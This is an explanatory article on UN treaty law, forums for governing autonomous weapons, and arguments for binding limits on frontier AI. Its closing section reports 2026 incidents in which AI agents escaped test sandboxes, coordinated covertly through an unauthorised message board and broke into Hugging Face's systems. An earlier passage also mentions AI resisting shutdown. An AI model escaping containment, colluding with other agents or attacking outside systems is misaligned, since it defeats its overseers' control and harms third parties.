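# Binding international rules on AI and permanent human oversight at the United Nations

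## The UN forums and what a binding rule on AI would be

Binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) would be duties that states owe one another under international law over how people build and use AI systems. Governments at the United Nations disagree about whether to create such rules by treaty, and whether a treaty should require that humans always keep control of certain decisions. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. A separate, newer debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Security Council held a meeting on AI in July 2023, and a UN forum on the governance of civilian AI first met in July 2026.

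Much of the disagreement is about what form a rule should take. In a treaty, the sentence "a human must approve every lethal attack" would be law for the states that join. In a General Assembly resolution it would be advice, and in a declaration that ministers sign at the end of a conference it would be a public promise.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a convention or a protocol can be a treaty. Diplomats in the weapons talks prefer the phrase "legally binding instrument", which covers all of these.

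Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording. All the states that drew it up must consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the text, and for most multilateral treaties, signature doesn't either. A state that signs subject to ratification signals that it intends to proceed towards ratification. Until it makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

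A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it when it ratifies it. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same effect. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the legislation it needs. That interval can last decades. The Geneva weapons talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The official list of its members, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, shows that Afghanistan signed in April 1981 and ratified in August 2017. The United States took 13 years to ratify, and Egypt, which signed on the same day as Afghanistan, has never done so.

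A treaty must then meet its own conditions for entering into force. The CCW required twenty ratifications and a further six months, and it entered into force in December 1983. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state outside the treaty is bound by one of its rules only if it accepts the obligation in writing or the rule also becomes customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

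States can also limit what they agree to by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of a provision for that state, whatever the state calls it. When Israel joined the CCW, it stated that a paragraph extending the convention to certain wars of national liberation "will have no effect", and it filed this as a declaration. The Vienna Convention bars a reservation if the treaty prohibits it or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state might therefore accept a treaty on autonomous weapons and try to use a reservation to exempt itself from the clause on human control. Drafters who feared this could prohibit reservations, but fewer states would probably ratify the treaty.

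A party's right to withdraw also depends on how the treaty is drafted. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

### Resolutions, declarations and Security Council decisions

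The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, makes recommendations to governments, but within the UN its resolutions can create a body or instruct the Secretary-General. The wording of resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), reflects this difference. The Assembly "encourages" states to assess the implications of military AI and "requests" a report from the Secretary-General.

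A majority of the Assembly can nevertheless produce a treaty text, though it cannot make the minority join. The Assembly adopted the text of the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which states then had to ratify. It also convened, by resolutions of 1977 and 1978, the conference that produced the CCW.

A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal duty. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create obligations, rather than on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of a text that states chose to call a "declaration" to avoid binding themselves, and the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, as an example of a declaration that was a treaty. A non-binding text may later acquire legal force if its content becomes customary law, as happened with provisions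 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Only the Security Council can impose a new duty on states that have not consented to it, because every UN member agreed in advance, in article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. A substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council is responsible for peace and security, and most of what it does on any subject is not a binding decision. It held a meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, but such meetings create no obligations.

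### The forums

| Forum | Who sits in it | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties; other states and organisations may attend its expert group | By consensus: one objection blocks a decision | Protocols, binding on the states that accept them; political texts |
| General Assembly and its First Committee (disarmament) | All 193 UN members | Simple majority in the committee; in the Assembly, two thirds on important questions; often without a vote | Non-binding resolutions; treaty texts for states to ratify; conferences |
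| Security Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto on matters of substance | Decisions binding on all UN members; statements and debates |
| Human Rights Council | 47 states that the Assembly elects | Simple majority | Non-binding resolutions; inquiries and expert reports |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Discussion; two Co-Chairs write a summary | The summary; later, "common understandings" |
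| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | No voting rule in its founding resolution | One report a year, without policy prescriptions |

The CCW is the only one of these bodies with a standing procedure for making weapons treaties. Its main text, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2001), as the parties amended it that year, contains mostly procedure, while separate protocols contain the restrictions on weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 117 parties to the protocol on incendiary weapons, 111 to the one on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants of war as of March 2025.

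A protocol on autonomous weapons would follow the same process. Any party may propose one. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General convenes a conference and invites all states. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only the states that accept it. If one side in a war has not accepted it, the states that have accepted it are still bound among themselves. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil wars for parties that accepted the 2001 amendment, but not riots and similar disturbances. Police use of an autonomous weapon would therefore fall outside it unless the new protocol set a wider scope, which the amended text allows.

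The consensus rule comes from the parties' practice and the mandates they give, not from the convention itself. The current mandate, which the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, dates from 2023. It instructs the Group of Governmental Experts, the body that drafts texts on autonomous weapons, to work out by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording allows for a treaty or something weaker. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the talks, lists both a legally binding instrument and a political declaration among the options in the Group's 2018 report, along with the view that existing law is enough. Even if every delegation accepted the elements, they would only be material for a treaty, and the parties would still have to decide what to do with them at their review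 conference in November 2026.

The UN discusses civilian AI in a separate forum that has no power to make treaties. The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The Panel's membership did go to a vote, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records 117 votes for the appointments and two against. The Panel's annual report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its topics include "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Its Co-Chairs are to consult governments on common understandings, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024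 agreement on digital cooperation that led to both bodies. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue.

The preamble of resolution 79/325 excludes military AI by describing the work of the Panel and the Dialogue as "limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators added this explicit exclusion late, in the draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Resolution 79/239, on military AI, likewise excludes the civilian domain. It also requested a report on areas other than autonomous weapons, which the Secretary-General has since delivered, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The UN has in effect divided AI into three categories: weapons that choose their targets, other military uses, and all civilian uses. A general-purpose model used by both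 a hospital and a military targeting cell falls into two of these categories, and neither resolution creates a body that could examine both uses.

### Autonomous weapons, frontier AI and the loop

UN texts call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most people start by defining these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition has no legal standing yet. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) refers only to a "working characterization" in the Group's draft. The wording matters because a treaty would not regulate anything outside its definition. "Frontier AI" is even harder to define because the term is relative. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a treaty would need a fixed measure, such as the computing power used in training or results on tests of dangerous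 abilities, and a way to revise it.

People also describe control by the human's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A missile battery with a human "in the loop" identifies an aircraft but holds fire until an officer approves. With a human "on the loop", the battery fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. Under the usual definition, the last two are autonomous weapons, but a battery that needs approval for each shot is not. People use the same terms for a bank's lending software or a court's risk scores. The terms describe the person's role, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to decide.

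### Three senses of "permanent"

Demands for permanent human oversight can mean continuous supervision, in which somebody watches the system for as long as it runs and can step in. This rule would govern how the system is operated and can apply to a mission that lasts twenty minutes.

They can also mean that people never hand over a certain decision to machines, however good machines become at it. At the first Global Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that machines may inform high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing but that humans must make them and answer for them, according to a UN News report in Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A rule of this kind need not require anyone to monitor the machines. A judge who passes sentence herself satisfies it even if she never looks at how the court's software runs.

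The third element is legal permanence, meaning a treaty duty with no end date. The three are independent of one another. States could forbid delegating lethal decisions to machines in a treaty that lapses after ten years, or require only supervision in a treaty that never lapses. A permanent oversight requirement in the full sense would forbid delegation and have no end date.

Treaty law can protect a human-control rule fairly well against the argument that technology has moved on, but much less well against a government willing to give notice and wait. Treaties without an end date usually allow withdrawal. Any party may leave the CCW or one of its protocols on a year's notice, although a party at war when the year runs out stays bound until the conflict is over. That exception would matter a good deal in a rule on weapons, because governments would most want to escape the rule in wartime.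 A state that had no right to withdraw, and came to think that machines now judged better than people, might plead a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. The plea would be weak, because governments are negotiating with the prospect of superior machines in mind. The parties could also amend the treaty, but an amendment binds only those that accept it.

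### Chronology

The CCW dates for 2026 are those that the parties fixed in November 2025.

- 2013: CCW parties agree the first mandate on autonomous weapons
- 2014, 2015 and 2016: informal meetings of experts in Geneva
- 2016: the Fifth Review Conference establishes the Group of Governmental Experts
- 13–17 November 2017: first session of the Group
- 2019: CCW parties endorse guiding principles
- 18 July 2023: Security Council meeting on AI
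- 15–17 November 2023: CCW parties adopt the current mandate
- 22 December 2023: General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons
- 22 September 2024: Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact
- 24 December 2024: resolution 79/239 on military AI
- 26 August 2025: resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue
- February 2026: the Panel members' three-year terms begin
- 2–6 March 2026: first session of the Group in 2026
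- 6–7 July 2026: first Global Dialogue, Geneva
- 31 August–4 September 2026: second session of the Group in 2026
- 7–9 September 2026: Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference
- 16–20 November 2026: Seventh Review Conference of the CCW

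## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps victims of war, has set out the most detailed case for a treaty. The ICRC (2022) says it has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. In 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and Secretary-General Guterres jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots*. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Larson 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made his own appeals that September and November.

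Austria put forward resolution 78/241, which the General Assembly passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, according to Common Dreams. The vote is a poor guide to support for a treaty, because the resolution was largely a way to collect governments' views, and the United States, which voted for it, has since resisted a timetable for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, provides a better measure. It counts over 70 states that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft from the Group of Governmental Experts. Of these, 66 are parties to the CCW, which is just over half of the convention's parties. Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany belong to a group of about 50 states that want action, and more than 30 Latin American countries called in 2023 for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

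Supporters rely on several separate arguments, and a government can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Users cannot foresee whom or what the weapon will strike

An officer who fires a guided missile at a radar station has chosen that station, whereas one who releases an autonomous weapon against radars in general has chosen an area, a period and a target profile. The profile is a generalised pattern, such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar emission, and the weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), its fullest legal statement on the subject, starts from the point that the user does not choose the particular person or object the weapon hits, and probably will not know when or where it will strike.

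The duties of international humanitarian law fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. They must direct each attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon must therefore make these judgments in advance for every strike it might make anywhere in its area until it stops operating, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this unless tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. A user who cannot understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects is in effect attacking without knowing what it will hit.

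The ICRC expects weapons that rely on machine learning, and some swarms, to fail that test. This conclusion goes further than its premises support. Gunners have always worked with probabilities, and a neural network whose inner workings nobody can explain may still have a well-measured error rate. The ICRC points out that an enemy will jam, hack and deceive a weapon in ways that peacetime tests do not reproduce. That is a good reason to distrust the measured rate, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of the weapon's behaviour as well as a prediction.

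### Distinction and proportionality need judgement in context

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A soldier who surrenders, or who lies wounded and defenceless, may not be attacked, and his status can change within seconds. The ICRC notes that a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like a man about to shoulder it. Even people disagree about the signals. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if he means to sell them, but not if he steals them for the enemy.

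Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Both sides of that comparison change with time and place. A bridge may have great military value on the morning the enemy plans to cross it and almost none the next day. Attackers must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either rule. The ICRC infers that people must make these assessments. It also infers that attackers may have to choose a weapon that leaves time to intervene over a faster autonomous one, if using the slower weapon is feasible.

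Some experts draw the opposite conclusion. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports their argument that the law should one day require AI in weapons, because an ordinary bomb or artillery shell cannot see what it will hit. The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought civilians widespread devastation and no better outcomes. That reply is not strong, since people chose most of the targets in those wars. A better reply is that the unguided shell is the wrong comparison, because many armies could instead use a guided weapon with an operator who watches the video and can both see the target and judge it.

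### Responsibility has gaps when software chooses the target

Türk argues that machines cannot make the judgements the law requires and that nobody can hold an object accountable. Holding a person accountable is also difficult, because a court can normally convict someone of an unlawful killing only if the accused intended the death or at least knew that it was likely. If an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus, the commander may have meant to hit a troop carrier, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier for a different war. Neither would have intended the deaths or known that they were likely, so the victims' families would have no one to accuse.

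The ICRC's legal paper does not cover accountability, but its premise that a human being always takes the decision to attack, and remains accountable for it, is hard to reconcile with the argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. If that premise is right, the law itself has no gap. Responsibility would still be difficult to prove, and a commander who made an honest and reasonable assessment would have committed no crime if the weapon went wrong, as is already the case with a missile that has a faulty fin. A treaty could make proof easier by requiring records and specifying who must approve each activation. Responsibility is therefore a better argument for regulating autonomous weapons than for banning them.

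### Killing by algorithm violates dignity

The moral argument is that before one person kills another, someone must weigh that particular life and take the decision upon themselves. This holds even if nobody makes a mistake. A weapon that matches a body to a profile turns the victim into what the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) calls "a thing to be processed", and also relieves the user of the decision. Guterres calls such killing morally repugnant and wants international law to ban it.

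Armies have long killed people without considering each one individually. A gunner who shells a trench at night knows nothing about the men in it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least decided that the men in that trench should be attacked that night, while the user of an autonomous weapon decided only that someone fitting a description should be attacked. This difference is real, but it grows with the time and area the weapon is given to search, so it is small for a weapon that searches one trench for ten minutes and large for one that roams a province for a week. The dignity argument therefore supports strict limits on time and area more clearly than it supports a ban on every weapon that selects a human target.

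### The weapons will spread to armed groups and police

Autonomous weapons need not be expensive. The computer modules that investigators found in Russian drones in 2026 cost a few hundred dollars each, and resellers sell them widely. The ICRC and Türk expect armed groups and criminals to acquire such weapons once armies have developed them.

They also expect police forces to want autonomous weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. According to Anews, Türk opposes even "less-lethal" autonomous weapons in policing, because a machine cannot tell whether force is necessary or whether something milder would do.

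A treaty would act on this problem indirectly. It would bind governments, not gangs, and a CCW protocol would not automatically cover the police. It could still stop armies from developing, stockpiling and selling finished weapons that others would copy or steal. The ICRC cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent. The number of mine victims fell steeply after the ban, although some military powers never gave the weapon up. Software is easier to copy than a mine, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might well have a smaller effect. Governments also have a strong motive to acquire these weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in an interview for The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* that autonomous weapons were "the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that had them.

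### What accurate machines would change

People who doubt the need for a treaty often say that the technology will improve, but how much this would help depends on what it gets better at.

Most of the case for a treaty would hold even if an autonomous weapon recognised objects without error. It would no longer hit civilian trucks by mistake, but a soldier it correctly identified might be surrendering, and a tank might be next to a full hospital. The user would also still have to foresee, when activating the weapon, what the situation would be when it struck.

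If the weapon could also assess surrender, military advantage and civilian harm as well as the best commander, its user could foresee that whatever it struck would be a lawful target, which is all that matters legally. The arguments from foresight and judgement would then rest only on the ICRC's reading of the law, under which only people may make these determinations. States already disagree about which limits follow from existing law. The responsibility gap would also matter much less, because it arises only when someone is killed unlawfully.

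The dignity argument would hold even if autonomous weapons became more accurate, since it doesn't depend on their making mistakes. The proliferation argument would also hold, and greater accuracy might strengthen it. A militia planning a massacre could use a weapon that reliably finds every man of fighting age in a district, and would have no reason to leave the legal safeguards switched on.

A government that wants a permanent oversight requirement should choose reasons that will still apply as machines improve. The argument that machines cannot recognise surrender, for example, would justify the requirement only until they could do so.

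### The two-tier approach

The ICRC's two-tier approach would prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons and restrict all others. Türk asked for prohibitions on the same two categories in November 2026: weapons that target people, and weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control. In September he had called for a ban on weapons that "can take lives without human involvement" (dpa-AFX, 2026). Read literally, that would cover a warship's automatic defences against aircraft, but he apparently does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

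The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) comments on the draft text before the Group's final session. The ICRC first asks governments to keep what the draft already contains. One paragraph prohibits using autonomous weapons when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. Others require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and variable conditions, so that the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

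The ICRC then proposes two additions:

- **A prohibition on targeting people.** It would forbid, in all circumstances, developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons with a target profile that otherwise represents people.
- **A restriction on targets.** It would confine the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the draft of July 2026 does not.

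In its legal paper the ICRC asks for limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike, and wants it used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also says a human user must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The August paper does not restate the limits on duration, area and supervision.

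Many of these restrictions match what armed forces already do. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the main exception. A treaty on the ICRC's terms would therefore change little for most armies today and would mainly limit their plans. The ICRC thinks now is the right time to agree on a treaty, because the bans that worked best, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in the 1990s, came before armies had fielded the weapons.

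The ICRC is also willing to begin negotiations in 2027 from a draft that lacks the ban on targeting people that it considers essential. It is relying on negotiators to add the ban later, although they will include governments that do not want it.

### Battlefield uses to 2026

The dispute over autonomous weapons is about attacks on people, or in places where people live. Nobody disputes that armed forces use these weapons against incoming missiles. In August 2026, Larson reported that, according to experts, no one had yet confirmed a use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

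There are several reported cases of autonomous weapons attacking people. In Libya in 2020, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, reportedly attacked retreating forces. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a more specific claim about a Ukrainian test in mid-2024, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The source is a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who spoke to *New Scientist* two years later. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video to watch. If so, no operator saw the deaths, and the figure of two must come from some other observation. The test remains an allegation, but if it happened as he described,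 it is the clearest known case of what the ICRC wants to prohibit.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that an AI system had guided the drone. Türk told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he was horrified by reports of autonomous drones, "allegedly" Russian, that had killed three Ukrainians "last month". He evidently meant this attack, which took place in July but was reported in August.

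According to Kramer, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would choose its exact target itself, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall before arriving. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence for autonomy. The drones, which flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting radio signals. Each contained a small Nvidia computer, and Ukrainian specialists who examined the unencrypted module said they found terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

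The deaths are not in doubt, and Nvidia confirmed that photographs of two other drones from the attacks show its module. Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts concluded that the fatal drone was choosing its own target. This is plausible, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine has tested its own self-targeting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

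Even if every detail is correct, the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered this drone, because its target profile was apparently a propane tank. The ICRC's proposals to limit targets to military objectives by nature and to bar use where civilians are present would have covered it. But humanitarian law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects, whatever guides the weapon, so the case is better evidence that the technology is in use than that the law has a gap.

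### Fighters in vehicles and buildings

A ban on targeting people raises a practical problem because fighters spend much of their time in vehicles and buildings. A weapon programmed to target pickup trucks would kill the people inside without having a person as its target.

The law on landmines already has this difficulty. In 1997 states banned mines designed to be set off by a person but left anti-vehicle mines lawful, although these kill drivers and passengers. The distinction depends on what triggers the weapon, and the ICRC has used similar wording for autonomous weapons. Under that wording, a weapon that searches for tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have crews.

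If the ban on targeting people stood alone, an army could evade it by describing its targets as trucks. The restriction to military objectives by nature would prevent most of this. A pickup, or a hotel where troops are sleeping, is normally a civilian object and becomes a military objective only while the enemy is using it for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. Under the two rules together, an autonomous weapon could not attack any of these.

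A soldier could still pick out a particular truck and let a drone home in on it, because the ICRC does not count navigation or locking on to a chosen target as autonomy. These exemptions would leave armies much of what they gain from the technology today. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation alone makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. A ban on targeting people is therefore workable in this kind of fighting, if negotiators restore the restriction on targets that the July draft left out.

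Some cases would remain hard, such as a system that searched for rifles. A rifle is presumably a military objective by nature because it is a weapon, but on a battlefield someone is usually holding it, so the system would in practice search for soldiers. The ICRC's phrase about profiles that "otherwise" represent people seems broad enough to cover such a system, though a government that wanted one would probably contest this.

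The rules would also favour insurgents over regular armies. Autonomous weapons could still attack an army's tanks and radars, but not insurgents who travel in pickups and sleep in houses. Governments fighting insurgents may well object to this. The ICRC accepts it because civilians fleeing the same battle may be driving trucks of the same shape.

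## The case for binding limits on the most capable AI systems

The case for a weapons treaty starts from the law of armed conflict, which already limits what an officer may attack. No comparable international law covers companies that train frontier models, so supporters of binding limits on these models first have to explain why governments need them. They argue that harm from AI crosses borders, that competitors spend too little on safety, that companies can withdraw voluntary pledges, and that some failures would be permanent. A government could accept all of this and still prefer to regulate its own companies by national law. The case for a frontier AI treaty therefore depends on how far these problems require states to act together.

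### Harm crosses borders

A government can inspect a chemical plant on its own territory, but it has no such power over an AI model that a company trains abroad, even if criminals use that model to attack the country's hospitals. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

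Very few countries build frontier AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Many other countries are poorly equipped to deal with any damage it causes. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

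Most states therefore have good reason to want a treaty, because they have no other power over the developers. The United States has much less reason, since it can regulate most of the world's frontier AI alone. A treaty that neither it nor China joined would leave out about nine tenths of AI computing capacity.

### Competitors spend too little on safety

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have one AI developer and must choose between careful development and racing. If both are careful, each gains 10 from the technology. If only one races, it gains 16 and the other gains 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gains 10.

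Racing is also dangerous. Each country that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 40. On average, then, both countries lose 4 for each country that races. Subtracting those losses gives the following results.

| | South is careful | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | North 10, South 10 | North 0, South 12 |
| **North races** | North 12, South 0 | North 2, South 2 |

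Whatever South does, North does better by racing. It gets 12 instead of 10 if South is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if South races. South is in the same position, so both race and end up with 2, although each would have had 10 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because a racer keeps all of its gains but bears only half of the danger it creates.

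A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, because North would still gain 2 by breaking its promise while South kept its own. Suppose instead that the two countries sign a treaty with inspections, that inspectors catch a cheat half the time, and that a country they catch loses 6 through sanctions. The average penalty for cheating is then 3. Racing against a careful opponent is now worth 9, less than the 10 for being careful, and racing against another racer is worth −1, less than 0, so both countries prefer to be careful. Any average penalty above 2 would have this effect. But if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 20, and governments are unlikely to agree to punishments that severe.

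The example also shows when a treaty is unnecessary. If each country stood to lose 80 in a disaster instead of 40, a country that raced would gain 6 but lose 8 on average from the danger it created, so each country would be careful for its own sake. A treaty helps most when governments think the danger is serious but worth risking for a lead. People who think AI could well kill everyone might therefore achieve as much by convincing the American and Chinese governments of this as by drafting a treaty.

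Competition between companies is a weaker argument for a treaty than competition between countries. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believes even worried developers fear slowing down because rival companies or countries could get ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so an American law could slow all three at once, and only the rivalry between countries needs an international agreement.

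Bengio does not accept that the companies are trapped. He told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is right that a company can choose the careful option and accept the loss, but the payoff example predicts that few will do so for long.

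### Companies can withdraw their pledges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is North's reasoning in the example, since the company will stop only when stopping doesn't put it behind.

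Seven months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that the company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Amodei may well mean it, but the company could revise this promise as it revised the earlier one.

Other pledges have similar weaknesses. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but the companies have no common benchmark. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that governments made only non-binding pledges at the first three international AI summits, which Britain, South Korea and France organised.

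States can leave treaties too, but they usually have to give notice, so the other parties have time to react. A company can change its policy overnight. A national law would also prevent companies from doing this, so the weakness of voluntary pledges supports binding rules in general, and a treaty only indirectly.

### Some failures cannot be undone

Governments often write safety rules after an accident, once they know what went wrong. Supporters of a treaty say this would not work for an engineered virus that has already spread, or for an AI system that has escaped its developers and can resist being shut down. They argue that the rules would have to be written before such an event, while the evidence is still incomplete.

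Some leading AI experts think the risk of such a disaster is substantial. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Common Dreams. These are personal judgements, and no one has a method for measuring such a risk. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, warned the Council against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

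The argument does not need a figure as high as Hinton's, because a government can loosen rules that prove too strict but cannot undo a permanent disaster. But delay also does permanent harm, since a patient who dies before a treatment arrives does not benefit when the rules are relaxed. Treaties are also harder to relax than national laws because the other parties must agree. The prospect of irreversible harm is therefore a stronger reason for strict rules on the few abilities that could cause it, such as helping someone design a pathogen, than for holding back AI in general.

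### AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The strongest evidence that developers can lose control of their systems comes from several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, programs that act on their own to carry out long tasks.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

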